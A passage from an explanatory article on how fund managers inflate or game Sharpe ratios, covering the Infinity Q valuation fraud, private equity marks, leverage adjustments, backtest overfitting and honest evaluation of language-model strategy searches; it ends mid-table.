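| Computer code for the range | Replaced "and" with "or", so a day counted if the index was above the lower limit or below the upper one | Added about $5 million to one swap |
| Start date | Entered February 2020 instead of December 2020 | Over $15 million for a swap worth about $5 million a month later, with the correct date |
| Trading days in a year | Used as many as 430 instead of 252 | Raised measured variance by up to 71% |
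| Choice of model | Valued 19 corridor swaps as ordinary variance swaps | Ignored the range altogether |
| Volatility data | Used 10 a.m. prices for a swap the fund had bought and 4 p.m. prices for a similar one it had sold | Allowed a favourable choice for each swap |

Some of the mutual fund's marks were impossible because they implied negative volatility. The seller of a variance swap earns the most if the index does not move at all, but the mutual fund reported gains above that maximum. The two funds also valued equal shares of a single trade at $8.5 million and $10.7 million on the same date.

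Valuation firms later recalculated what the funds had been worth. The mutual fund figures below are net assets, and the hedge fund figures are based on total assets.

| Month end | Mutual fund, reported | Mutual fund, recalculated | Mutual fund overvalued by | Hedge fund overvalued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | $429 million | $400 million | 7% | 12% |
| December 2019 | $770 million | $678 million | 14% | 16% |
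| March 2020 | $1,052 million | $635 million | 66% | 137% |
| September 2020 | $1,635 million | $1,149 million | 42% | 84% |
| December 2020 | $1,808 million | $1,399 million | 29% | 70% |

In the first quarter of 2020, the mutual fund reported a 9% gain. The recalculated figures imply that each share lost about 25%, while the hedge fund index that Infinity Q used as its benchmark lost 9%. The false returns attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from new investors, and by September the two funds together were overvalued by more than $1 billion.

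At the end of May 2020, Infinity Q valued one swap at $15.8 million, while the bank on the other side valued it at $71,968 a day later. The final payments on the swaps supported the banks' marks, although a bank may have reason to mark such a contract low. When the auditor chose a swap marked at more than $22 million for an independent check, Velissaris forged its terms, according to the SEC, and the auditor's expert arrived at a similar value. The swap paid about $4 million when it expired three months later.

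Hiring an outside pricing service gave little protection because the manager still supplied the inputs. The firm that kept the mutual fund's accounts had told Infinity Q in 2018 that any price not downloaded directly from the service counted as the manager's own.

Velissaris pleaded guilty in November 2022 and later tried to withdraw the plea, but the judge refused, as Godoy (2023) reported in *Infinity Q founder sentenced to 15 years for lying about asset values*. He agreed to forfeit about $22 million. Infinity Q sold the swaps for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their marks, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced*. Investors were to get back about $570 million, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Founder, Former CIO of Infinity Q Sentenced to 15 Years*.

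### Private equity marks during fundraising

A private equity fund usually lasts ten years or more, but its manager tries to raise the next fund between the third and sixth years. Most of the fund's companies are still unsold then, so new investors have to judge the manager largely by the companies' reported values. These investors tend to judge a fund by its rank among funds that started in the same year, not by its Sharpe ratio.

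*Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) covers more than 800 US-focused funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Managers whose current buyout fund ranked in the top quartile raised a new fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quartile. Among small, young or little-known managers, the rate was 9.4 times as high. The average buyout fund's rank peaked three quarters before fundraising ended, at 6.9 percentile points above its lifetime average, and then declined.

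An honest manager could produce the same peak by selling a successful company and then raising money on the strength of the sale. To separate this from inflated marks, Barber and Yasuda looked at funds that had sold few companies. Among these funds, only those with less established managers showed the peak, and these managers marked their companies down more often and by larger amounts after the fundraising. Barber and Yasuda also calculated what an investor would have earned by buying into a fund at its reported NAV and holding to the end. Buying into a less established manager's buyout fund during fundraising returned 11 cents less per dollar invested than the comparison purchases. For venture capital funds, the difference was not statistically significant.

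Brown and colleagues dispute how well the tactic works. In their sample of 2,071 funds, those that raised a successor continued to beat the stock market on average afterwards. Only the funds that never raised one showed a rise in returns followed by losses relative to the market. Funds whose performance fell after the fundraising period, which suggests that their earlier marks were too high, were less likely to raise another fund. They conclude that investors see through much of the exaggeration, and that the best managers tend to understate their marks to avoid suspicion.

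This is good evidence that inflated marks are not a reliable way to raise money, but Brown and colleagues could not observe when unsuccessful managers had looked for investors. They assumed it was about three years before the fund's last report. Some of those managers may have had bad luck later. By contrast, a study of individual deals described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) found no inflated valuations, and attributed high marks during fundraising to managers who hurry to invest unspent money beforehand.

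The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both large samples suggest that managers with little reputation to lose inflate their marks, and neither finds inflation across the industry. Marks are often too low just before a sale. In Barber and Yasuda's data, each dollar a buyout fund paid out reduced its NAV by only 76 cents, which suggests that companies typically sold for more than their marks.

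### The dispute over "volatility laundering"

Reported prices can be right on average and still make an investment look much safer than it is. Cliff Asness, a co-founder of the investment firm AQR, calls this "volatility laundering". In *Why Does Private Equity Get to Play Make-Believe With Prices?*, he argues that private equity funds buy companies with borrowed money, so when shares fall by 25%, the funds' holdings have probably lost at least as much. In the 2008 financial crisis, private equity indices fell by at most about 28%, compared with about 55% for small, cheap listed companies, according to *Interview with Cliff Asness of AQR Capital Management* (Imerman, 2026).

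Investors may take too much risk if they use the reported volatility to decide how much to buy. Suppose a pension fund will accept a volatility of 10%. If listed shares have a volatility of 20%, it can put half its money in them and the rest in cash. If private equity has a reported volatility of 10%, the fund can put all its money there, although the true volatility may be 20% or more. In a short crash, market prices may recover before the reported prices catch up. Asness worries more about a fall that lasts many years, after which the fund might have to sell at prices it had not planned for.

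Defenders reply that market prices are themselves poor estimates of value. In Money Management's *PE immunises super funds from valuation noise*, Claire Smith of the asset manager Schroders said that private valuations rest on fundamentals and leave out market noise. Russell Investments' *Demystifying private equity valuations* reports that public markets lost 24% in the nine months after November 2021 and then gained 22% over the next year, while private equity lost 3% and then gained 9%. Russell attributes the smaller swings to a more conservative approach to valuation.

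Over the whole period, public markets lost about 7% and private equity gained about 6%. If the reported prices of private companies had only filtered out a temporary fall, the two returns should have ended closer together. Either the private companies did better or their reported prices had still not caught up, and these figures do not show which. Some market movements are probably noise, but an investor who has to sell during one must still accept the market price.

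Another reply is that investors benefit from not seeing daily prices, because they are less tempted to sell in a panic. Asness concedes in AQR's *I Did Not Predict What Is Going on in Privates* that this can be valuable. He objects that investors used to earn extra returns for putting up with illiquidity, and may now accept lower returns to get illiquidity. He presents this as a conjecture and does not estimate the size of the effect. He also has a commercial interest, since AQR competes for the same investors' money, and he admits to some professional jealousy.

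Both replies work best for an investor who stays until the end. One view in Buyouts' *LPs zero in on valuations* is that interim marks hardly matter by then, because the final sales determine the return. But the marks matter a great deal if investors can join or leave at the marked price, as Smith acknowledged. Suppose a fund has 100 shares marked at $1 each, but its assets are worth only $80. If the holders of 50 shares withdraw at the marked price, they take $50 and leave $30 for the other 50 shares. The remaining investors lose 40% instead of 20%, even if the manager chose the marks honestly.

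### Private credit in 2026

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and the loans rarely trade. AQR mentions people who promote these funds with Sharpe ratios of 10. A fund could report such a ratio if it earned 5% a year above the riskless rate and its reported volatility was 0.5%. If the true volatility were 5%, the ratio would be 1.

Lenders to the same company can choose different marks. Suppose two funds have each lent a troubled company $100 million for five years at 10% interest. If one discounts the payments at 11%, it values its loan at about $96 million. If the other uses 14% because it considers the company riskier, it arrives at about $86 million. With no trades to compare, both can defend their figures. US funds known as business development companies publish a mark for each of their loans, so outsiders can look for such gaps. A large gap between the marks on identical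 loans shows that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

A manager can also postpone the event that would force a markdown. If a borrower cannot pay $10 of interest on a $100 loan, the lender can add the interest to the debt. The lender then records $10 of income and a $110 loan, and nobody reports a default. Imerman's interview with Asness cites this as a reason to distrust private credit's low default rates. The arrangement can be sensible if the borrower's trouble is temporary, so it does not by itself show that the loan's reported value is false.

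Regulators have paid more attention as the market has grown. Preqin's *Three takeaways on private equity valuations* reports that the SEC named the valuation of illiquid assets as a focus of its 2025 examinations. In late September 2026, the SEC issued a notice reminding companies to value private credit rigorously and to disclose their methods, according to *SEC urges rigor as private credit market expands* (Volkova, 2026). A week later, *The worry hanging over private credit* (Dimauro, 2026) reported allegations by investors that some of the most prominent Wall Street firms had inflated their valuations.

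Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Private credit roundup*, described a gap in July between what funds said their assets were worth and what investors might have to accept to get out immediately. Cox Capital Partners had just offered to buy investors' shares. A bidder profits by paying as little as impatient sellers will take, so such bids are not neutral estimates of value. But an investor who needs cash may have no better offer, and a Sharpe ratio calculated from the funds' reported values does not include the risk of having to sell for less.

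## Changing leverage after seeing past results

The manager of a fund that trades only index futures cannot choose the fund's valuations or smooth its returns, because futures prices are public. The manager can still raise the Sharpe ratio by changing the fund's leverage in response to its results so far. Constant leverage leaves the ratio unchanged because the mean and standard deviation rise in proportion. If the manager doubles leverage only after a bad start, the two no longer rise in proportion, and the ratio changes.

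### More risk after losses

*Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) illustrates this with a stock that nobody can forecast. Each quarter it rises 10% with probability 60% or falls 10% with probability 40%, regardless of its past returns. Riskless assets pay nothing, and the manager wants the highest possible Sharpe ratio for the year's total return.

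The best policy starts with 109% of the fund in the stock. The share rises to 148% after one losing quarter, 208% after two and 314% after three. It falls to 79% after one winning quarter, 59% after two and 44% after three. The table compares the results with those of simply holding the stock.

| Rising quarters | Probability | Stock held all year | Leverage adjusted each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
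| 4 | 13% | +46% | +32% |
| 3 | 35% | +20% | +21% |
| 2 | 35% | −2% | +4% |
| 1 | 15% | −20% | −21% |
| 0 | 3% | −34% | −59% |
| Mean | | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Standard deviation | | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The adjusted fund earns less in the best years and loses far more in the worst, much like a fund that has sold options. Cvitanić and colleagues point out that a manager copying those sold options by trading the stock would have to take more risk after losses.

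If investors judge the manager every six months, the manager starts each half-year with 103% in the stock and moves to 138% after a loss or 75% after a gain. This maximises each half-year's ratio but lowers the full-year ratio to 0.40. The conflict between short-term and long-term ratios grows with the investor's horizon. In one example, the stock has an expected return of 10% a year and a volatility of 20%, and the riskless rate is 3%. A manager who targets a 10% return and maximises the ratio every quarter gets a five-year ratio of 0.64, while the highest possible is 0.92.

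### The leverage rule

Goetzmann and colleagues derived a rule for a manager who is partway through an evaluation period. Let h and H be the fund's mean excess return and Sharpe ratio so far, and let f and F be the expected excess return and Sharpe ratio for the rest of the period. Leverage changes f but not F.

A variance is the average squared return minus the square of the mean. Since the past standard deviation is h/H, the average squared excess return so far is h² + h²/H², or h²(1 + 1/H²). If a is the fraction of the period that has passed, the mean M and the average square Q for the whole period are:

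M = ah + (1 − a)f

Q = ah²(1 + 1/H²) + (1 − a)f²(1 + 1/F²)

The whole-period Sharpe ratio S satisfies S² = M²/(Q − M²), which we can rearrange as 1 + 1/S² = Q/M². To maximise S, the manager therefore minimises Q/M². Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives f(1 + 1/F²)M = Q. When we substitute for M and Q, the terms in f² cancel, which leaves:

f = h(1 + 1/H²)/(1 + 1/F²)

The fraction a has dropped out, so the best leverage is the same early or late in the period. If H equals F, then f equals h, and the manager should aim for the same return as before. The whole-period ratio also rises with F, so the manager should use the option-selling portfolio that maximises F and then apply the rule to it.

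Suppose 40% of the period has passed, the fund's volatility so far is 15%, and F is 0.6. If the manager keeps the volatility at 15%, the expected excess return for the rest of the period is 9%. The table compares this choice with the best one.

| Past mean | Past Sharpe ratio | Best expected future return | Whole-period ratio at 9% | Whole-period ratio at best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | −0.13 | As high as possible | 0.29 | Up to 0.43 |
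| 2% | 0.13 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 6% | 0.40 | 12% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 14% | 0.93 | 8% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For a past mean of 2%, 1/H² is 56.25 and 1/F² is 2.78, so f is 2% × 57.25/3.78, or 30%. To reach it, the manager has to more than triple the fund's leverage, which raises its volatility to about 50%.

Nearly all the benefit of changing leverage comes after a bad start. A manager with a past mean of 14% should cut the expected return from 9% to 8%, but this raises the ratio by only about 0.002. Moving entirely into riskless assets would reduce the whole-period ratio to 0.48, because the mean would fall by 60%, from 14% to 5.6%, while the standard deviation would fall by only 22%.

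If the past mean is negative, the rule has no finite answer, because more leverage always raises the ratio by making the early losses a smaller part of the whole record. But the gain soon levels off. With a past mean of −2%, an expected return of 30% produces a ratio of 0.40, close to the limit of 0.43.

That limit also gives the manager a reason to gamble early. The manager can still expect a ratio of nearly 0.43 however badly the period starts, while a good start can lead to a much higher one. Goetzmann and colleagues compare this to holding an option, which is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain.

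These calculations use the expected mean and variance of the remaining returns, and the actual returns may be much worse. Suppose the evaluation period is five years, so three remain. If F is an annual ratio of 0.6 and returns follow a bell curve, the average excess return over those three years still has a 15% chance of being negative. Leverage doesn't change that probability, but a manager who has tripled it will lose about three times as much.

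### Other measures and trading costs

The same rule maximises M-squared. To maximise the information ratio computed from the plain difference between fund and benchmark returns, the manager applies the rule to that difference. A fund that is behind its benchmark then takes larger positions relative to it.

The 2007 version of this research extended the argument to other popular measures, including Jensen's alpha. *Manipulation in U.S. REIT Investment Performance Evaluation* (Alcock, Glascock and Steiner, 2012) summarises the 2007 version's reasoning that alpha is easier to game than the Sharpe ratio, because any alpha above zero counts as outperformance, whereas a fund's Sharpe ratio must exceed the market's. High trading costs do not prevent gaming, and they matter especially little here because the manager can apply the leverage rule by changing leverage once, partway through the period.

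### Mutual fund tournaments

Investors' behaviour gives managers another reason to take more risk after a bad start. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) describes how new money flows mainly to the funds with the best results for the calendar year, creating a competition that economists call a tournament. A manager who is behind in June may therefore gamble on catching up by December.

Brown, Harlow and Starks tested the idea on 334 American growth funds in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996). They divided each fund's volatility late in the year by its volatility earlier in the year, and found this ratio tended to be higher for funds that were behind at mid-year. According to figures reproduced by Cvitanić and colleagues, about 55% of the trailing funds had an above-median ratio, compared with 45% of the leading funds.

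Managers could produce this pattern without competing for new money. Cvitanić and colleagues simulated 3,000 funds whose managers aimed only to maximise their annual Sharpe ratios. Between 59% and 67% of the trailing funds had an above-median increase in volatility, depending on the target return. So even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show whether managers are trying to attract money or to improve their ratios.

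Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared when he measured volatility with daily returns, which give much more precise estimates than six monthly ones. He attributed the earlier result to correlation between daily returns, which biases volatility estimates based on monthly data.

The usual statistical test also treats funds as independent, although many belong to the same fund families and their returns move together. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, applied this test to 811 growth funds from 1976 to 1994. They found significant evidence of tournaments in five consecutive years and of the opposite in four others. When they allowed for correlation between funds, only one of the 19 years remained significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

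Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a further bias. Ranking funds by their mid-year returns also sorts them by risk, because the riskiest funds tend to lead in a rising market. Their measured volatility then drifts back towards the average, so they seem to have reduced their risk even if their managers did nothing. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found evidence of tournaments, with trailing managers increasing risk.

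A fund's volatility can also rise because its stocks have become more volatile after falling in price. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, proposed using funds' holdings to separate such changes from those made by managers. The distinction matters when testing the leverage rule, because the rule also predicts that volatility will rise after losses.

Hedge funds provide more direct evidence because US regulators collect data on their leverage. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* used 10,274 annual records from confidential filings for 2013 to 2022. In the second half of the year, the worst-performing fifth of funds raised their leverage by 10 percentage points more than their peers. But the effect on risk was small. Monthly volatility, which averaged 4%, rose by about 0.2 percentage points more for a fund at the bottom of the mid-year ranking than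 for one at the top.

The best-performing hedge funds also increased their volatility relative to funds with middling performance, although under the leverage rule they would usually have reduced it. Among trailing funds, those whose investors could withdraw quickly increased their risk the most. Both findings suggest that managers were responding more to investor flows and fees than to the Sharpe ratio. Funds that borrowed shifted risk less than those that did not, possibly because their lenders restrained them. A losing fund may have trouble borrowing enough to raise its leverage sharply.

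### Property trusts

Real estate investment trusts (REITs) are companies that own property and must earn most of their income from it. This leaves them little room to sell options, but US rules do not limit their debt. Alcock and colleagues studied 147 REITs from 1991 to 2009 to see whether their managers used leverage to improve their scores.

Trusts whose short-term debt increased between the second and third quarters tended to have a better information ratio for the year. Their Sharpe ratio also improved when the researchers measured excess returns against ten-year government bonds, but not clearly when they used Treasury bills. The researchers suggest that managers waited until they could see that the first half had been poor, then used short-term debt because it was easy to reverse.

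This is weak evidence of gaming. The same increase in debt was associated with a lower alpha, and changes in short-term debt at other times of the year were not significantly associated with either ratio. The regressions also did not test the leverage rule's central prediction, that the trusts that borrowed were the ones that had started the year badly.

Alcock and colleagues also found that the median trust beat the stock market on alpha but not on the MPPM, which is designed to resist manipulation. This could have happened without gaming, because single trusts were much more volatile than the S&P 500, and the MPPM penalises volatility that doesn't affect alpha. The researchers acknowledge that serial correlation in property returns might explain some of the differences between measures. The median trust's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.098, below the index's 0.118, so any attempts to game that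 ratio had little success.

### Volatility targeting and market timing

A manager can have good reasons to change leverage. For example, a volatility-targeting fund does so to keep its risk steady. If its target is 10% a year, it puts half its money in stocks when it expects their volatility to be 20%, and all of it when it expects 10%.

A fund can raise its Sharpe ratio by holding less stock when it expects high volatility, which gives investors a better balance of risk and return. Suppose calm and turbulent months are equally common, and stocks have a mean excess return of 1% in both. Their volatility is 2% in calm months and 6% in turbulent ones. With constant leverage, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.22. A fund that holds a third as much stock in turbulent months as in calm ones has a ratio of 0.33. The gain requires a good forecast of volatility, and it disappears if expected returns are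 high enough in turbulent months. Investors could follow the same rule with an index fund, so the higher ratio is not evidence that a manager can pick stocks or predict returns.

A skilled market timer predicts returns and raises leverage before the market rises. If a fund holds only the market, its average excess return equals its average leverage times the market's average excess return, plus the covariance between leverage and the market's excess return. The covariance measures whether leverage tends to be high when the market does well. It is positive for a skilled timer and zero on average for a manager who follows the leverage rule without any information about future returns.

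| Reason for changing leverage | After the fund loses money | When the market becomes more volatile | Relation to later market returns | At the start of a new evaluation period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the ratio | Leverage rises | No regular pattern | None | Leverage returns to its starting level |
| Volatility targeting | Leverage often falls, since losses tend to come with volatility | Leverage falls | Not necessarily any | No change |
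| Skilled timing | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast | Higher leverage precedes higher returns | No change |

Gaming is hardest to distinguish from the behaviour of a manager who borrows more after a fall because stocks look cheap. Cvitanić and colleagues also model a market in which expected returns rise after prices fall, which gives an honest investor a reason to buy more after losses. The evaluation date helps to separate this investor from a manager who is gaming the ratio. In their example of six-monthly evaluations, the gaming manager goes back to 103% at the start of each period, whether past results were good or bad. A manager who simply thinks stocks are cheap has no reason to make that change on an evaluation date.

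An investor who knows the fund's leverage each month can also divide each month's excess return by that month's leverage, then recalculate the ratio. For the manager with a past mean of 2%, this lowers the whole-period ratio from 0.45 to 0.40. The adjustment would also remove any benefit from volatility targeting or skilled timing, so it measures how much the changes in leverage contributed to the ratio, but not whether they were justified.

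## Reporting the best of many strategies

An investor who knows a fund's leverage each month can correct for changes in it, but can't tell from a single record how many others the manager discarded. Suppose a researcher tests 100 trading strategies on five years of past prices and shows investors only the best one. Even if all 100 are worthless and every return is calculated correctly, the best will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.13 on average, more than double the US stock market's long-run ratio of 0.45.

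### The expected best of many worthless strategies

With five years of independent returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.447. The measured ratios of worthless strategies therefore form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.447. To predict the best of N strategies, we need to know how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of N independent draws usually lands. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for this number, which we can call K:

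K = 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))

Here z(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. When N is 100, the first term uses 2.33, which one draw in 100 exceeds, and the second uses 2.68, which one draw in 272 exceeds. The weights come from extreme value theory. K is then 2.53, and multiplying it by 0.447 gives 1.13.

| Worthless strategies tested | K | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
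|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

K grows slowly with the number of trials, so the first few dozen trials cause most of the inflation. With five years of data, 45 independent trials raise the expected best ratio to 1. With two years, seven are enough. The usual significance test doesn't correct for this, because it treats the best strategy as if it were the only one tested. Among 100 worthless strategies, there is a 90% chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 2.

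Bailey and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. They tested 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day of the month to trade, whether to buy or sell short, how long to hold the position and what loss would trigger an early exit. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. In a test that ignored the other 8,799 rules, the probability that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%, even though the prices contained no pattern. If the rules had been independent, the expected best ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. But many of them traded on nearly the same days, so they amounted to far fewer than 8,800 independent trials.

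Choosing the luckiest strategy does not by itself make future losses likely. In a simulation of strategies without a trend, the winners had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half of the data and about zero in the second. Bailey and colleagues also argue that heavily optimised strategies tend to lose money afterwards, because markets often reverse. They find such losses in their simulations only after building a reversal into the returns, so how often this happens in real markets remains an empirical question.

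### Fund incubation

Fund companies can select lucky records using real money. In fund incubation, a company starts several small funds with its own capital, runs them privately for a few years, then opens the best ones to the public and closes the rest. Suppose it starts ten independent funds, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. After three years, the standard error of each fund's measured ratio is 0.58, so the highest of the ten will be about 0.9 on average. By then the fund is also old enough for its first Morningstar star rating. An auditor could confirm every return it reports without learning about the other nine funds.

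Incubation is slower and more expensive than backtesting, which limits the number of trials. But a company can get a similar result without intending to. Bailey and colleagues note that large mutual fund groups typically close poor performers and replace them. The surviving funds give investors an inflated impression of the company's skill.

They compare undisclosed trials to an old fraud. A swindler sends a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. Each month, the swindler repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings.

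### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. It first calculates a threshold, the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce, and then asks how confidently the reported ratio exceeds it. Let V be the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all N trials, S the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, and T the number of periods in its record. Then:

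threshold = √V × K

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1) × S²/4)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95. Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are, and equals 3 for a bell curve. A Sharpe ratio is harder to estimate when returns are negatively skewed or often extreme, and the last square root adjusts for this.

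Suppose a strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.40 over 60 months, or 1.39 a year, and its returns follow a bell curve. If it was the only trial, the threshold is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.998. If it was the best of 100 trials whose monthly ratios had a standard deviation of 0.129, which is about what luck alone would produce, the threshold is 0.129 × 2.53, or 0.327. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.71, well below 0.95. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it falls to 0.65. Adjusting for skewness and kurtosis only helps if the record includes some of the bad months.

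The test also depends on an honest count of the trials. If the researcher in this example reports only five of the 100 trials, and the spread of the ratios stays the same, the result rises to 0.97 and the strategy passes. An investor who cannot inspect the research process cannot check the count.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another approach is to examine how well the selection process works. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of overfitting as the chance that the strategy that performs best in one part of the data will rank below the median in the rest.

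To estimate the probability of overfitting, a researcher collects the returns of every strategy tested and cuts the period into an even number of blocks, usually 16. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks out of 16. For each choice, the researcher finds the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the chosen blocks and checks its rank in the other eight. The estimate is the share of choices for which that strategy ranks in the bottom half in the other eight blocks.

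For the 8,800 rules tested on random prices, the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%, so picking the best rule was no better than picking one at random. Bailey and colleagues then generated new prices with a real monthly pattern. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 found with random prices, but the estimated probability of overfitting was only 13%.

Because the method compares strategies only with each other, it can mislead in both directions. If all the strategies are about equally good, the winner in one half will often rank low in the other, even though it is a good investment. If a researcher adds hopeless strategies to the list, a mediocre winner will outrank them in both halves and the estimate will fall. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding such strategies, and against using the probability to guide a search for strategies, because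 researchers who try to minimise it will overfit to it as well.

### Language models as strategy researchers

A language model can propose and test a hundred strategies in about an hour, which makes undisclosed trials a bigger problem. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, addressed this by building a system that automatically records every trial. The model assembles strategies from a list of approved components, such as recent returns or trading volume, instead of writing code, and the system tests each strategy after deducting trading costs. The first search used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 453 large US stocks. The model worked with data from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay kept 2022 to 2025 for a final test.

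GPT-4.1 made 100 proposals, 99 of them valid, which brought the total to 102 trials including the starting strategies. The best strategy bought some stocks and sold others short based on their recent price swings and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. But its deflated Sharpe ratio, measured against the threshold of 1.21 for 102 trials, was 0.86, so the strategy failed the test. From 2022 to 2025 it gained 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

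Gençay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, and ran another on 39 exchange-traded funds that held stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. The fund search used data from 2007 to 2016, and its final test used data from 2017 to 2025.

| Best strategy found | Sharpe ratio in the search period | Sharpe ratio in the final test | Probability of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
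| GPT-4.1, US stocks | 1.69 | 0.18 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, US stocks | 0.44 | −0.33 | 51% |
| GPT-4.1, exchange-traded funds | 0.37 | −0.23 | 80% |

The 1% in the first row shows the weakness of ranking strategies against each other. Most of the other candidates lost money in both periods, so the winner kept its high rank even though its profits almost disappeared.

No strategy found by a language model survived in any of the searches. In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, every winner made money in the final test, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. But simply holding the stocks over the same years gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, and the winners' deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29.

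These results do not prove that the strategies were worthless, because four years is too short to confirm a moderate Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach a t-statistic of 2. An S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.67 in the four-year test, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 1.3, so it would not have passed either. In the nine-year test, the index fund and an equal mix of the 39 funds passed, but none of the active strategies did, not even one that followed recent price trends and gained 55%. The tests can therefore identify a good investment when they have enough data, but they will miss many moderately good ones.

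Keeping data for a final test works only if the researcher uses the data once. If a strategy fails and the researcher tries another on the same data, the final test becomes part of the search. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that allows each candidate one attempt on the final data and records the attempt before opening the data. In one case, a language model proposed selling puts on a fund of Nasdaq stocks on Mondays and Tuesdays, with the puts expiring the same day, and buying cheaper puts to limit losses. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first stage and 3.34 in the second, but only 0.26 in the final stage. It still made a small profit, so a change in the market may explain part of the fall. But an investor who had relied on the second stage would have expected far more.

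### Look-ahead leakage

Even with an accurate count of trials and unused test data, a backtest can be wrong because of look-ahead leakage, where the strategy uses information that was not available at the time. To see whether statistical tests would catch this, Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the search period and passed every statistical test, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

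The final test didn't expose the leak, because its data also included tomorrow's returns, and the ratio there was 51.5. Correcting for the number of trials removes the effect of luck, but the planted strategy's returns didn't depend on luck. It would have earned them every year if anyone could have traded on tomorrow's prices. Gençay therefore prevented leakage by leaving future data off the list of components available to the model.

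A ratio of 35 would make any experienced investor suspicious, so the planted strategy illustrates the limits of the tests better than it illustrates a typical leak. Zhang reports a more realistic leak. Of 138 trading hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market, only one passed the formal tests, and it turned out to depend on trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was supposed to predict.

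Language models can also leak information into a backtest through their training. A model trained on text from 2023 may have learned which companies did well that year, even if the backtest supplies only earlier data. Restricting the model to approved components limits how it can use this information, but its choice of strategy can still reflect what worked in that period. The strategies in Gençay's searches failed even though any such information about the test period would have helped them.

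### Moving the threshold inside the search

In the August study, Gençay applied the deflated Sharpe ratio after each search had ended. In a November follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), the search recalculated the threshold, √V × K, after every trial and accepted a strategy only if it beat both the threshold and the best strategy so far. The system checked the winner again at the end and, if it no longer exceeded the threshold, reported that no strategy could be certified.

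This arrangement can save money as well as prevent false claims. In one version, the search stopped once the threshold had equaled or exceeded the best ratio for three trials in a row. Each search ended after eight or nine trials instead of about 100, and cost around $0.10 instead of $1.80. None of these searches certified a strategy, and their results in the final test were statistically indistinguishable from those of the longer searches.

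But it also creates a new way to game the measure. The threshold depends on the search's own trials, so whoever proposes the strategies can change it. Adding a mediocre trial lowers the threshold, even though more trials mean more chances to get lucky.

After N trials, the variance V of the Sharpe ratios is the sum of their squared deviations from the average, divided by N − 1. If the next strategy's ratio equals the average, its deviation is zero, so the sum stays the same but the divisor rises to N. This multiplies V by (N − 1)/N and lowers the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N).

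Meanwhile, K rises because there is one more trial. K is roughly proportional to √(ln N), so it rises by a fraction of about 1/(2N × ln N). The combined effect on the threshold is:

fractional change ≈ −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is at least 3. At 100 trials, one more average strategy lowers the threshold by only about 0.4%, but the effect accumulates. The table shows a search that completes 30 trials with a standard deviation of 0.50, then adds 30 strategies with exactly average ratios.

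| | After 30 trials | After 30 more average ones |
|---|---|---|
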